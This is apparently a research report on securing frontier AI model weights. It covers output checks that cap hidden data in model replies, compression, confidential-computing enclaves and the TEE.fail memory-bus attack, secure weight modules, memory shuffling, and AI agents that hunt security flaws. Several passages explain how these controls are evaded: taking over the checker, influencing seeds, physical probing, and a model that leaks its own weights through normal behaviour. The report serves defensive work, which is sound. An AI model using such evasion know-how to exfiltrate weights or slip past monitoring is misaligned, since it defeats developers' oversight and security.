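The team then measured how many choices remain in practice. They had four open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B, write replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With Qwen3-30B, the largest, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the replies' capacity, which is at most about 0.08 bits per token, or one bit every 12 or 13 tokens. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

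The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit on what a thief could send without producing tokens that the checker would reject. It does not depend on guessing the thief's method, and Rinberg and colleagues expect a real thief to manage much less. They did not stage thefts and count how many they caught, so the paper has no detection rate in the usual sense. All four models are also far smaller than a frontier model.

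The ceiling translates into time as follows:

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ (daily output × fraction that can carry hidden data)

| Weights | Output per day | Fraction | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 (no checking) | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.005 | 200 days |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 0.005 | 20 days |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | 0.005 | 2,000 days |

Since the paper's figure is "less than" 0.5 per cent, the times in the lower three rows are minimums. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting many months may not matter, because the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. But at the commenter's higher traffic estimate, a small model could be stolen in under three weeks, and Greenblatt expected upload limits to work worst for small, popular models.

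The theft could also take longer, because a tighter proof applies if the accomplice cannot learn the seed and the thief has little time to search for convenient replies. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of positions leave a choice between two tokens. That limits the leak to about 0.02 bits per token, which would lengthen the theft from 200 days to about 800. They call the estimate a simplification, since a thief might find prompts that leave more positions open.

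The longer times all assume that the thief wants to avoid detection. A thief who doesn't care about being detected can fill the replies with stolen data, and only the cap slows the theft. The developer then has about a day to notice and cut the connection, so checking is of little use without a cap and an incident team that can act within hours.

### False alarms and computing costs

Rinberg and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the share of honest tokens that the checker wrongly flags. It is under 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. If a developer checked 12,460 replies a day, each 1,000 tokens long, the lower rate would produce about 1,250 false alarms a day and the higher rate about 125,000.

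Either way, staff could not investigate every flagged token. They would have to add up the scores by customer, by machine or over time and look for clusters. The paper leaves the choice of grouping to the developer, because the best one depends on how the thief spreads the data. A developer could also hold back any reply that contains a dangerous token and have the model write it again. This would affect about one in ten honest 1,000-token replies at the lower rate, which might be tolerable, and nearly all of them at the higher rate.

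Checking replies takes modest computing power if the developer checks only a sample. Processing existing text in one pass is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it. If 1 per cent of replies carried hidden data, 460 random samples would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 samples would have the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte replies sends 500 million of them, so 12,460 is about one in 40,000. If a thief tampered with only one reply in 10,000, the developer would have to check about one in 400 for the same confidence. But the thief could then send at most 100 megabytes a day and would need 27 years to send a terabyte.

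The second system is probably the larger expense. The verification server needs its own trusted copy of the model and code, isolated from the servers it checks, and the developer must store every prompt and reply securely. The check offsets some of this expense by also finding ordinary faults, such as a bug in the software that serves the model. The paper's acknowledgements thank Jacob Lagerros for practical insights from using the scheme in real-world settings.

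### Compressing honest replies

Another way to slow a thief is to shrink legitimate traffic and lower the cap to match. Greenblatt suggested compressing each reply using a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate, with one copy inside the protected data centre and another outside. Because both copies make the same predictions, the data centre only needs to send what the outside copy could not have predicted. Greenblatt thought this might shrink the text a hundredfold, but was very unsure.

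*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), by Rinberg, Carrell, Simon Henniger of Harvard, and Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic, tested this and two more drastic methods. The times in the table are the blog post's rough estimates, which assume 1 terabyte of weights, 1 terabyte of replies a day, and a cap that falls in proportion to the traffic.

| Method | Tested on | Compressed size | Time to steal at the lower cap |
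|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 100% | 1 day |
| Prediction by a small model | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5 days |
| The same, with add-ons trained on particular topics | Chatbot conversations | 9–10% | 10 days |
| A short rewrite of the reply, then compression | Mathematics and coding problems | 3–4% | 20 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | Mathematics, science and coding problems | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days, if it always worked |

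Compression based on a small model's predictions is lossless, so the customer gets exactly what the strong model wrote, whereas a rewrite gives the customer a shorter text. Choosing the most compressible of several candidates changed accuracy on the test problems by only a few percentage points, but the researchers did not measure whether the chosen text was clear or complete.

In the method with ten answers, Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and then asks ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus, a stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Opus can work out the questions by simulating Haiku, so only its ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected servers.

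The results are weaker than the compression figures suggest. With Opus's help, Haiku corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of its mistakes on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, depending on the benchmark. But Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On school mathematics it corrected 23 per cent with Opus's help and 19 per cent alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the figures were 8 and 6.5 per cent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Most of the gain seems to come from Haiku checking its work again. Opus also had the correct answer in front of it when it replied, which it would not have in real use. According to the blog post, the method is not ready for production, so 10 to 20 days is the realistic gain for now.

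Tenfold compression would not turn 200 days into 2,000, because the two papers' methods slow different kinds of thief. Checking slows a thief who wants to avoid being caught and so has to hide data in the few free choices available. Lossless compression slows a thief who does not mind being caught, but it removes only what the outside model can predict, so data hidden in those free choices passes through intact.

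### When a model does not repeat itself

Both methods assume that a model gives nearly the same result when run twice on the same input. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this by sending one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. Across all the replies, the next token was always the same at about 95 per cent of points, and at about 5 per cent it was one of two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, the replies diverged at only 0.2 per cent of points. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from running a large, busy service, which is where a developer would use the check.

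If replies vary more than expected, the developer must either keep the threshold strict and accept more false alarms, or loosen it and let a thief send out more data. If a looser threshold let through 2.5 per cent of capacity instead of 0.5, the 200 days would shrink to 40. The team did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one approves it, often making the service 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, which widens the range of replies a checker must accept. One possible remedy is to make the servers settle near-ties between tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

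Compression is more fragile because the copies of the weaker model must agree exactly. Each step of decoding depends on the one before, so a small mismatch can ruin the rest of the message.

### What gets past the limits

Neither tool stops someone from carrying out a disk. Preventing that takes guards, searches and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and assume that the thief cannot send signals in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. A cap also doesn't stop a thief who has copied an encrypted backup from a less protected server and needs only the key, which is small enough to send out under any cap.

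Neither tool protects small secrets. At 0.5 per cent of a terabyte a day, a thief could still send out 5 gigabytes unnoticed, enough for some 400,000 documents of 2,000 words. Algorithmic insights therefore get no protection, and neither do small add-ons that adapt a model to a customer's private data. In the blog post's example, a team sends out a gigabyte a day, and an add-on of 100 megabytes could leave in 2.4 hours.

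A cap on outgoing data also has to cover every place that holds the weights. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each may send out a terabyte a day, a thief who has broken into all of them can take out ten terabytes a day. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies. An intruder may not need to take the weights at all. Greenblatt pointed out that an intruder could use the model inside the data centre, without the developer's monitoring.

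The check fails completely if a thief gains control of the checker, alters the logs or learns which replies the checker will pick. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several independent verification servers with separate staff, tamper-evident logs and a strict cap on each server's traffic. In the main text, they allow outside attackers to choose the seeds, but in an appendix they write that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if a thief can influence the seeds, so a developer should generate them itself. The check also misses a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same.

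The scheme is meant to help a developer move from RAND's level 3 to level 4. At a developer below level 3, an insider with access to the logs or the checker could switch off the protection the calculations depend on.

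## Hardware that keeps model weights encrypted

Encryption makes a stolen disk of model weights useless to a thief who lacks the key, which protects against a kind of theft that egress limits do not stop. Developers can already encrypt weights in storage and on the network with ordinary software, but a chip normally needs the unencrypted weights to do the calculations that run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet fast enough for AI models. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory while the service runs, and anyone with full control of that server can copy them.

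Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor reserves an isolated area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives. The operating system cannot read its contents, and neither can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. The weights still have to be decrypted, but this happens only inside the enclave.

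### From encrypted file to reply

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote its white paper with Anthropic to show how such a system could serve an AI model. The design needs some preparation. The developer encrypts the weights, deposits the key with a key service, and writes a small program that can load and run the model. It also records the program's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. From then on the process has seven steps:

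1. The server's operator starts the enclave, and the hardware measures the program that it loads.
2. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights from ordinary storage.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The server's operator relays the message but cannot open it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
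5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted link.
6. A customer's question arrives. If the customer has encrypted it for the enclave, nobody else can read it on the way.
7. The reply leaves through a predefined channel, which is the enclave's only connection to the outside. An egress limit on that channel still helps, in case the program inside has a flaw.

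The hardware checks usually happen only when the server starts, so they add no delay to individual questions, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

Most systems need two enclaves, one on the AI chip and one on the server's main processor. A program on the main processor sends the AI chip its work and handles the weights unencrypted, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out, so protecting only the AI chip would leave the weights exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler design, with one fewer enclave to attack, in which only the AI chip can decrypt the weights and the main processor passes on data it cannot read.

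Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the AI chip's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes them as unencrypted, with the hardware only controlling who may read them. It gives a plausible reason, which is that the chip rereads its weights for every token it generates, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who could probe that memory directly might recover the weights.

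### Who controls the key

Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, because it may already support enclaves. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could grant themselves access by editing a policy, and the provider could also access the key. A developer that runs its own key service avoids these risks, but it must verify attestations correctly, which is difficult.

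The strictest option puts the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's levels 4 and 5 as effectively requiring this. It is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights.

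Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it, for example by having several parties build the program independently and compare the results. Machine-checked proofs could provide stronger assurance. The developer must also withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave program. Otherwise an attacker can run one with a known flaw, let the key service send it the key, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

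### What developers can buy

NVIDIA, which dominates the market for AI chips, has sold chips with a confidential mode since the H100 in 2023. Its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, can also encrypt the traffic between up to eight chips in a server. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each chip during manufacture, and an NVIDIA online service checks the chips' attestations. The next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a version called Confidential Bare Metal to companies that build frontier models and want to run them in other firms' data centres.

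The three largest American cloud providers all offer enclaves: Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space, and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines on Azure. Google also lets companies run its Gemini models on their own premises on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA says this keeps the customer's questions private and prevents the customer from getting at the model. Privacy seems to be driving much of the demand. Cohere's *Security Model*, for instance, explains how the Canadian AI company's encrypted service hides customers' questions and answers from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. VentureBeat reports that a survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC found 18 per cent of organisations using confidential computing in production and 57 per cent testing it.

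OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, so that a developer can verify each chip cryptographically and the weights stay encrypted until a chip loads them. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* covers the proposal, which includes five other security measures. OpenAI also appears to have a team working on this, since its undated job notice *Hardware Platform Security Architect* lists key management, enclaves and confidential computation on AI chips among the team's tasks.

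*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer customers' requests. It also reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. It is unclear how much of any company's traffic already runs this way. One forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

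### What the protection costs

In early measurements on the H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that confidential mode reduced tokens generated per second by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less for larger batches of requests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a larger loss when many requests arrive at once, and the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit earlier. *EnclaveX* (2026) covers the newer H200 and shows the same pattern as Chrapek and Copik's study, with high overhead for small inputs and batches and lower overhead for large ones.

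Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested Blackwell chips by running the same workloads on one server with the protection on and then off. NVIDIA ran a similar comparison with a 397-billion-parameter model.

| Chip | Source | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Chrapek and Copik | Answering questions | 4–8% |
| H100 | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | Two models of 7 and 30 billion parameters under load | 11.5–20.2% |
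| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight chips, tuned software | 1.5–3% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight chips | 10–13%, or 24% with a low-precision number format |
| B300 | NVIDIA | 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% |

The spread is wide because encryption slows communication with the AI chip but hardly slows the calculations. Every command from the main processor to the chip travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that had taken 4.5, making it about 50 per cent longer. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the commands of a step into one in a synthetic test,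 the slowdown fell from 141 per cent to 4 per cent. Another large delay came from the way the serving software fetched each new token from the chip, and a software patch removed it.

Encrypting traffic between AI chips reduces its bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent, and no software patch recovers that bandwidth. The loss matters little when a model writes long answers, but a lot in training, where the chips constantly exchange results.

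The lowest figures for performance loss come from companies that benefit from reporting low ones, and they depend on software that most developers would have to patch themselves. Frontier developers have the engineers to do that, so a loss of a few per cent is realistic for them on Blackwell. A service that needs 10,000 chips would need about 300 more at a 3 per cent loss and about 2,500 more at 20 per cent.

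### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from off-the-shelf parts costing less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the traffic between them. That traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. SC Media reports that this weakness made the attack possible.

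Researchers extracted secret keys from the enclaves of Intel's and AMD's current server processors. On some fully updated machines, these included the keys that sign attestations, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that a program is running in an enclave. Because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the main processor's enclave, the researchers could also pass NVIDIA's checks while running AI workloads without any protection. A key service that accepted the false statement would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

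TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on older DDR4 memory. The new attack works on DDR5, which the latest confidential servers use. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories but do not plan to fix the problem. The SL5 draft likewise notes that vendors do not claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. RAND's requirements for levels 4 and 5 include enclaves protected against physical attack, which today's products seem unable to provide.

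Attackers can exploit other weaknesses without physical access. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their internal software, which allowed an attacker to load a malicious update, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Vendors can correct this kind of flaw with a software update, but an update cannot stop attacks that use a device on the memory connection.

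For a developer that rents its computers, confidential computing still prevents many potential thieves from reading the weights, including the provider's remote administrators, other customers on the same machine, and hackers who have taken over the operating system. It does not reliably stop a technician who can open the server and work undisturbed, or a government that can order the provider to let its agents in. The parts for the TEE.fail attack cost less than the budget RAND assumes for an amateur, but the attack takes much more skill than amateurs have.

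Such a developer therefore also needs physical security, and its contract has to require locked cages, cameras, two people present whenever someone opens a server, and inspections to check that these measures are in place. The developer should also control the key service itself and release keys only to machines on a list, so that an attestation key stolen from a server not on the list is useless. A compromised server on the list would still receive the key. Running a model on a customer's premises is riskier still, because the customer controls the room and has unlimited time to attack the hardware. A developer might reasonably limit such installations to models whose theft it could tolerate.

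### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues also describe a secure weight module, a sealed hardware unit that would store the weights, do all the computing with them, and not depend on the building in the same way. The idea comes from hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks and others keep encryption keys. These boxes encrypt or sign data with a key but never release the key. A secure weight module would likewise take in questions and return answers, but have no command for reading the weights.

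The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked hardware that keeps model weights encrypted eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. It goes further than today's chips in several respects.

| | Confidential chips on sale | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Software within the protected boundary | Dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers | No general-purpose software, only fixed functions in hardware |
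| What it can compute | Any program | Running a finished model, and possibly a few other operations |
| Physical attack | Vendors make no claim to resist it | Sensors detect intrusion and the device erases its secrets |
| Default holder of the keys | The chip maker | Undecided |
| Status | In use | Proposal |

The chip inside would have a short list of permitted instructions, none of which could copy weights. Its memory would have one part for the weights, which the developer could write to only once, and another for questions, answers and intermediate results. Fixed pathways between the two would let weights reach the calculating circuits but never the area from which answers leave. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything outside its list. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might be able to prove properties of its design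 mathematically.

Designing the module's interface is a separate research problem, because a model's answers also reveal something about it. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return only a few likely tokens instead of the probabilities of all tokens, withhold the model's reasoning, add a little noise, or monitor for customers who seem to be collecting answers systematically. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely offer, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI models. Even a perfect module would do nothing against distillation.

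A prototype would need a safe interface, a chip that can only run models, an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a leading state, and a system for attestation, keys and updates. Work on the interface could start at once, because researchers can test on ordinary chips how much a given form of output reveals. The enclosure will take longer. The existing American standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, was not written with leading states in mind, and Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms of 18 months to four years to develop something stronger. If work had begun when their paper appeared in July 2026, the enclosure would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030, and the parts would still have to be combined. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production, which is late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

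Model size is another difficulty. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least six. One sealed unit would have to enclose several powerful chips and let out their heat without leaving openings for a probe. Alternatively, several modules could share a model and exchange intermediate results over encrypted links, but this would bring back some of the communication overhead that slows confidential chips today. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the module's slowdown below 10 per cent, and expect the chip's design to affect speed more than the security features do.

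### Shuffling the weights in memory

A developer could add some protection much sooner with software. CloakLM, from researchers at Georgia Tech, scrambles the locations of the weights in an AI chip's memory. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order of the model's layers. This layout makes the chip fast to load, but it also lets a thief who copies the raw memory easily work out which numbers belong where.

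CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters each layer across small pages of memory that it can reshuffle later, and fills the connection between the main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic. The software that runs the model keeps a table of where each piece is stored, so the model's answers do not change. Greenblatt's proposal for upload limits included a related technique.

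Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks. In the first, they copied a chip's memory and tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In the second, they simulated a device that listens to the connection between the main processor and the AI chip. Without CloakLM, the device could be used to copy a small image classifier perfectly. With the layers shuffled, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 50, no better than guessing between two answers.

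The added delays are small. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown while the model was answering. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. If loading time keeps growing in proportion to model size, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to start, though the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters.

Jain and colleagues describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Their attacker tries page orderings one after another, but the memory still contains the real weights, and a cleverer thief might find statistical patterns that show which pages belong together. CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system is trustworthy, whereas confidential computing assumes that it may not be. Anyone who controls the operating system can read the table, so a disloyal administrator could easily defeat CloakLM, and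 it can't replace an enclave. It could still be a low-overhead addition to one, because it would make plain weights in the chip's memory harder to use if stolen.

### Training on thousands of chips

All these tools work best on a finished model. But developers save snapshots of the weights during months of training, and a late snapshot may be almost as valuable as the final version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design. They mention two options for getting a model safely into an enclave: training it inside one, or hardening the training servers as far as possible and destroying every unencrypted copy as soon as training ends.

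Training frontier models inside enclaves is currently limited by slow data transfer between servers. The slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured was for eight chips in one server, but training a frontier model takes many thousands. Chips in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so the data has to go through the main processors over an encrypted connection. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, that connection carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second, against about 52 without protection. They did not measure training across servers, but the slowdown would probably be much greater than 13 per cent.

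Rubin's rack-wide protection helps, but Jain and colleagues note that it ends at the edge of the rack, and that a single unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for the whole cluster. TDISP, an emerging industry standard, would let AI chips and network cards communicate directly inside the protected boundary, but it depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the platform Asad and Grunseid tested. Until they are available, a developer that wants to protect training has to rely mainly on isolated and closely guarded clusters.

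### Debugging without looking inside

An enclave also keeps out the developer's own engineers. NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off the tools that show how long each calculation takes, because an attacker could use the timings to infer secrets. Some timers return negative numbers. Engineers can still observe activity on the main processor and the overall speed, but they have to infer what is going wrong on the AI chip. Gekker and colleagues say a similar obstacle to wider use is that a team that suspects a break-in cannot simply inspect the enclave's memory.

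Turning on an enclave's debugging mode lets anyone who controls the server see what the enclave is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service will release the key to an enclave in this mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside an enclave too. It is safer to debug the same code on unprotected machines with a model that nobody would want to steal, but this will miss faults that appear only with the real model or under full load. This approach suits a stable customer-facing service much better than a research team that rewrites its code every day.

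### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it can be trusted. NVIDIA puts that key into the chip, runs the service that checks the attestation, and supplies the reference values. If a spy stole NVIDIA's master keys, or a government forced the company to misuse them, a false attestation would look the same as a real one. A saboteur at the manufacturer could also plant a flaw in the hardware or its software, and an AI developer would have little chance of finding it.

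Using several vendors does not add security here as it does with paired network encryptors. A confidential server has a main processor from Intel or AMD and an AI chip from NVIDIA, and the weights pass through both unencrypted, so an attacker who breaks either one can steal them. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be about 2 per cent (1 − 0.99²). TEE.fail showed that an attack on Intel's and AMD's processors could also undermine NVIDIA's checks.

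A developer could design its own chips and decide who holds the signing keys. OpenAI is developing Jalapeño, a chip for running models, with the chip company Broadcom, and planned to put the first ones into use by the end of 2026. This would make OpenAI less dependent on NVIDIA, but it would still have to trust Broadcom and the factory, and it would also have to protect the signing keys from its own insiders.

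## AI that finds and repairs flaws in a developer's own software

Egress limits, access systems and enclaves all depend on software, and a bug in any of them could let an intruder through. Companies have long used scanners that look for known patterns of bad code. AI models can now read a whole codebase, follow data from one part to another and suggest repairs. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) describes one such tool, Claude Code Security.

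### From suspected flaw to tested repair

One of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) lists on its public dashboard was in OpenSC, open-source software for smart cards. The program set aside 32 bytes of memory for a value and copied the value in without checking its length. A longer value would overwrite whatever came next in memory, which can crash a program or let an attacker take control of it. An AI tool would typically deal with a flaw like this in seven steps:

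1. The model reads the code and traces where outside data enters the program and what happens to it.
2. It proposes a flaw, in this case that a value longer than 32 bytes will overwrite neighbouring memory.
3. It starts an isolated copy of the program, feeds it a value of 40 bytes and records what happens.
4. If the program misbehaves, the model writes a fix, such as a line that rejects long values.
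5. It feeds the same 40 bytes to the repaired copy, then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that normal values still work.
6. A human reviewer examines the fix and the evidence, and accepts or rejects it.
7. The company deploys the fix and tests the live system again.

The third step, reproduction, removes most of the false reports. A model that only reads code can overlook a check elsewhere in the program that already blocks long values, and its mistaken explanation will sound as convincing as a correct one. A crash does not depend on the model's judgement, and the input that caused it later serves as the test of the fix. If nothing happens, the flaw may still be real, because the isolated copy may lack a service or setting that the real system has. Some flaws, such as an account with too many permissions, cause no crash, so somebody has to define what would count as a breach before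 a tool can test for one.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

The most detailed public description of such a system is OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. The company declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people to look for flaws across hundreds of its systems. It is now turning that sprint into a permanent operation, which it calls the Defense Factory. The agents run on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and their work has five stages:

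- **Inventory:** agents list the company's systems, the code each one runs and the team that owns it.
- **Discovery:** agents scan the code for flaws and add reports from other sources, such as older scanners.
- **Validation:** agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment.
- **Ownership:** agents send each confirmed flaw to the team responsible.
- **Repair:** agents write and test a fix, people review consequential changes, and a further check tests the fix after deployment.

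A central system creates the isolated environments and manages passwords and policies. Each run gets a new environment that is deleted afterwards, so one test cannot distort the next. Agents record what they learn about a system in a shared file so later scans can focus on what has changed. Another layer monitors the agents, which is a sensible precaution because a model that can find a way into OpenAI's systems could also use it to break in.

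OpenAI reproduced 19.5 per cent of its findings and reports a false-positive rate of 0.81 per cent after this step. If that rate applies to the reproduced findings, then out of 1,000 findings, 195 would be reproduced and one or two of those would be wrong. The other 805 would not necessarily be false alarms. Working copies of the services were difficult to set up, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish a flaw that did not reproduce from a test that had not run properly.

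At first, the agents gave severity labels that were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions, so the team standardised the instructions and compared the results with human reviewers' priorities. It also paused sending reports until the agents got better at recognising duplicates, which made up 37 per cent of findings. Later checks showed that approved fixes had not always reached every machine that needed them.

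Codex wrote all the fixes, and OpenAI later withdrew 0.53 per cent of them. That figure includes only fixes that caused a problem somebody noticed, so a fix that blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but left another open would count as a success. OpenAI sells the tools it describes, and it gives almost no absolute numbers apart from 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day.

### Checking changes and searching for attack paths

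Developers also need to catch new flaws as engineers introduce them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company uses Codex to check code changes for flaws before they go live. He writes that other models continuously look for attack paths, which are sequences of weaknesses that together lead an intruder to something valuable. These weaknesses include faulty code, wrong settings and accounts with too much access.

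Brockman tried this on his personal website, using a model that anyone could buy. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Outsiders could forge emails from his address, the site used an insecure version of a common code library, and some traffic travelled unencrypted. Many were probably harmless alone, but an attacker might have combined them. The model fixed them in about an hour.

Frontier developers have good reason to look for combinations of flaws because a single flaw is unlikely to expose their weights. In July's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. Fixing any one weakness in a combination can block that attack, so a developer does not have to fix everything at once.

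Anthropic also uses Claude before there is code to check. Claude reads a project's design document, compares it with a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and suggests precautions. Once the company trusted Claude's assessments, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk as low enough. This saved the security team most of the time it had spent on such reviews, but it also means that security specialists may not notice when Claude wrongly rates a project as low risk.

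### How many flaws the tools find

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes him calling the number "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, partner organisations that tested their own software with the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

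The 18,000 issues are hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. An "issue" could be anything from an outdated library to a flaw that lets an attacker into the training cluster. The count also doesn't show how many flaws remain, which is what matters to an attacker. Measuring that requires a test with flaws whose locations the organisers already know.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling about 54 million lines of code. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs.

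Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, so a company that ran only one of them would have found fewer. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Models have improved a great deal since the contest, and a frontier developer can spend far more than $152. But the results suggest that a scan can find most flaws and still leave many. If Anthropic's 18,000 were 75 per cent of the flaws present, 6,000 would remain, and if they were 95 per cent, nearly 950 would.

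### Why repairs lag behind

A developer can order its engineers to fix flaws in its own systems, but it has no such power over open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Frontier developers depend on a lot of this software. Anthropic has published flaws it found in open-source programs including the Linux operating system, the encryption library OpenSSL, and Firecracker and runc, which companies use to isolate workloads from the rest of a machine.

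Anthropic's dashboard tracks what happened to the findings that its models made in open-source software between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
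| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

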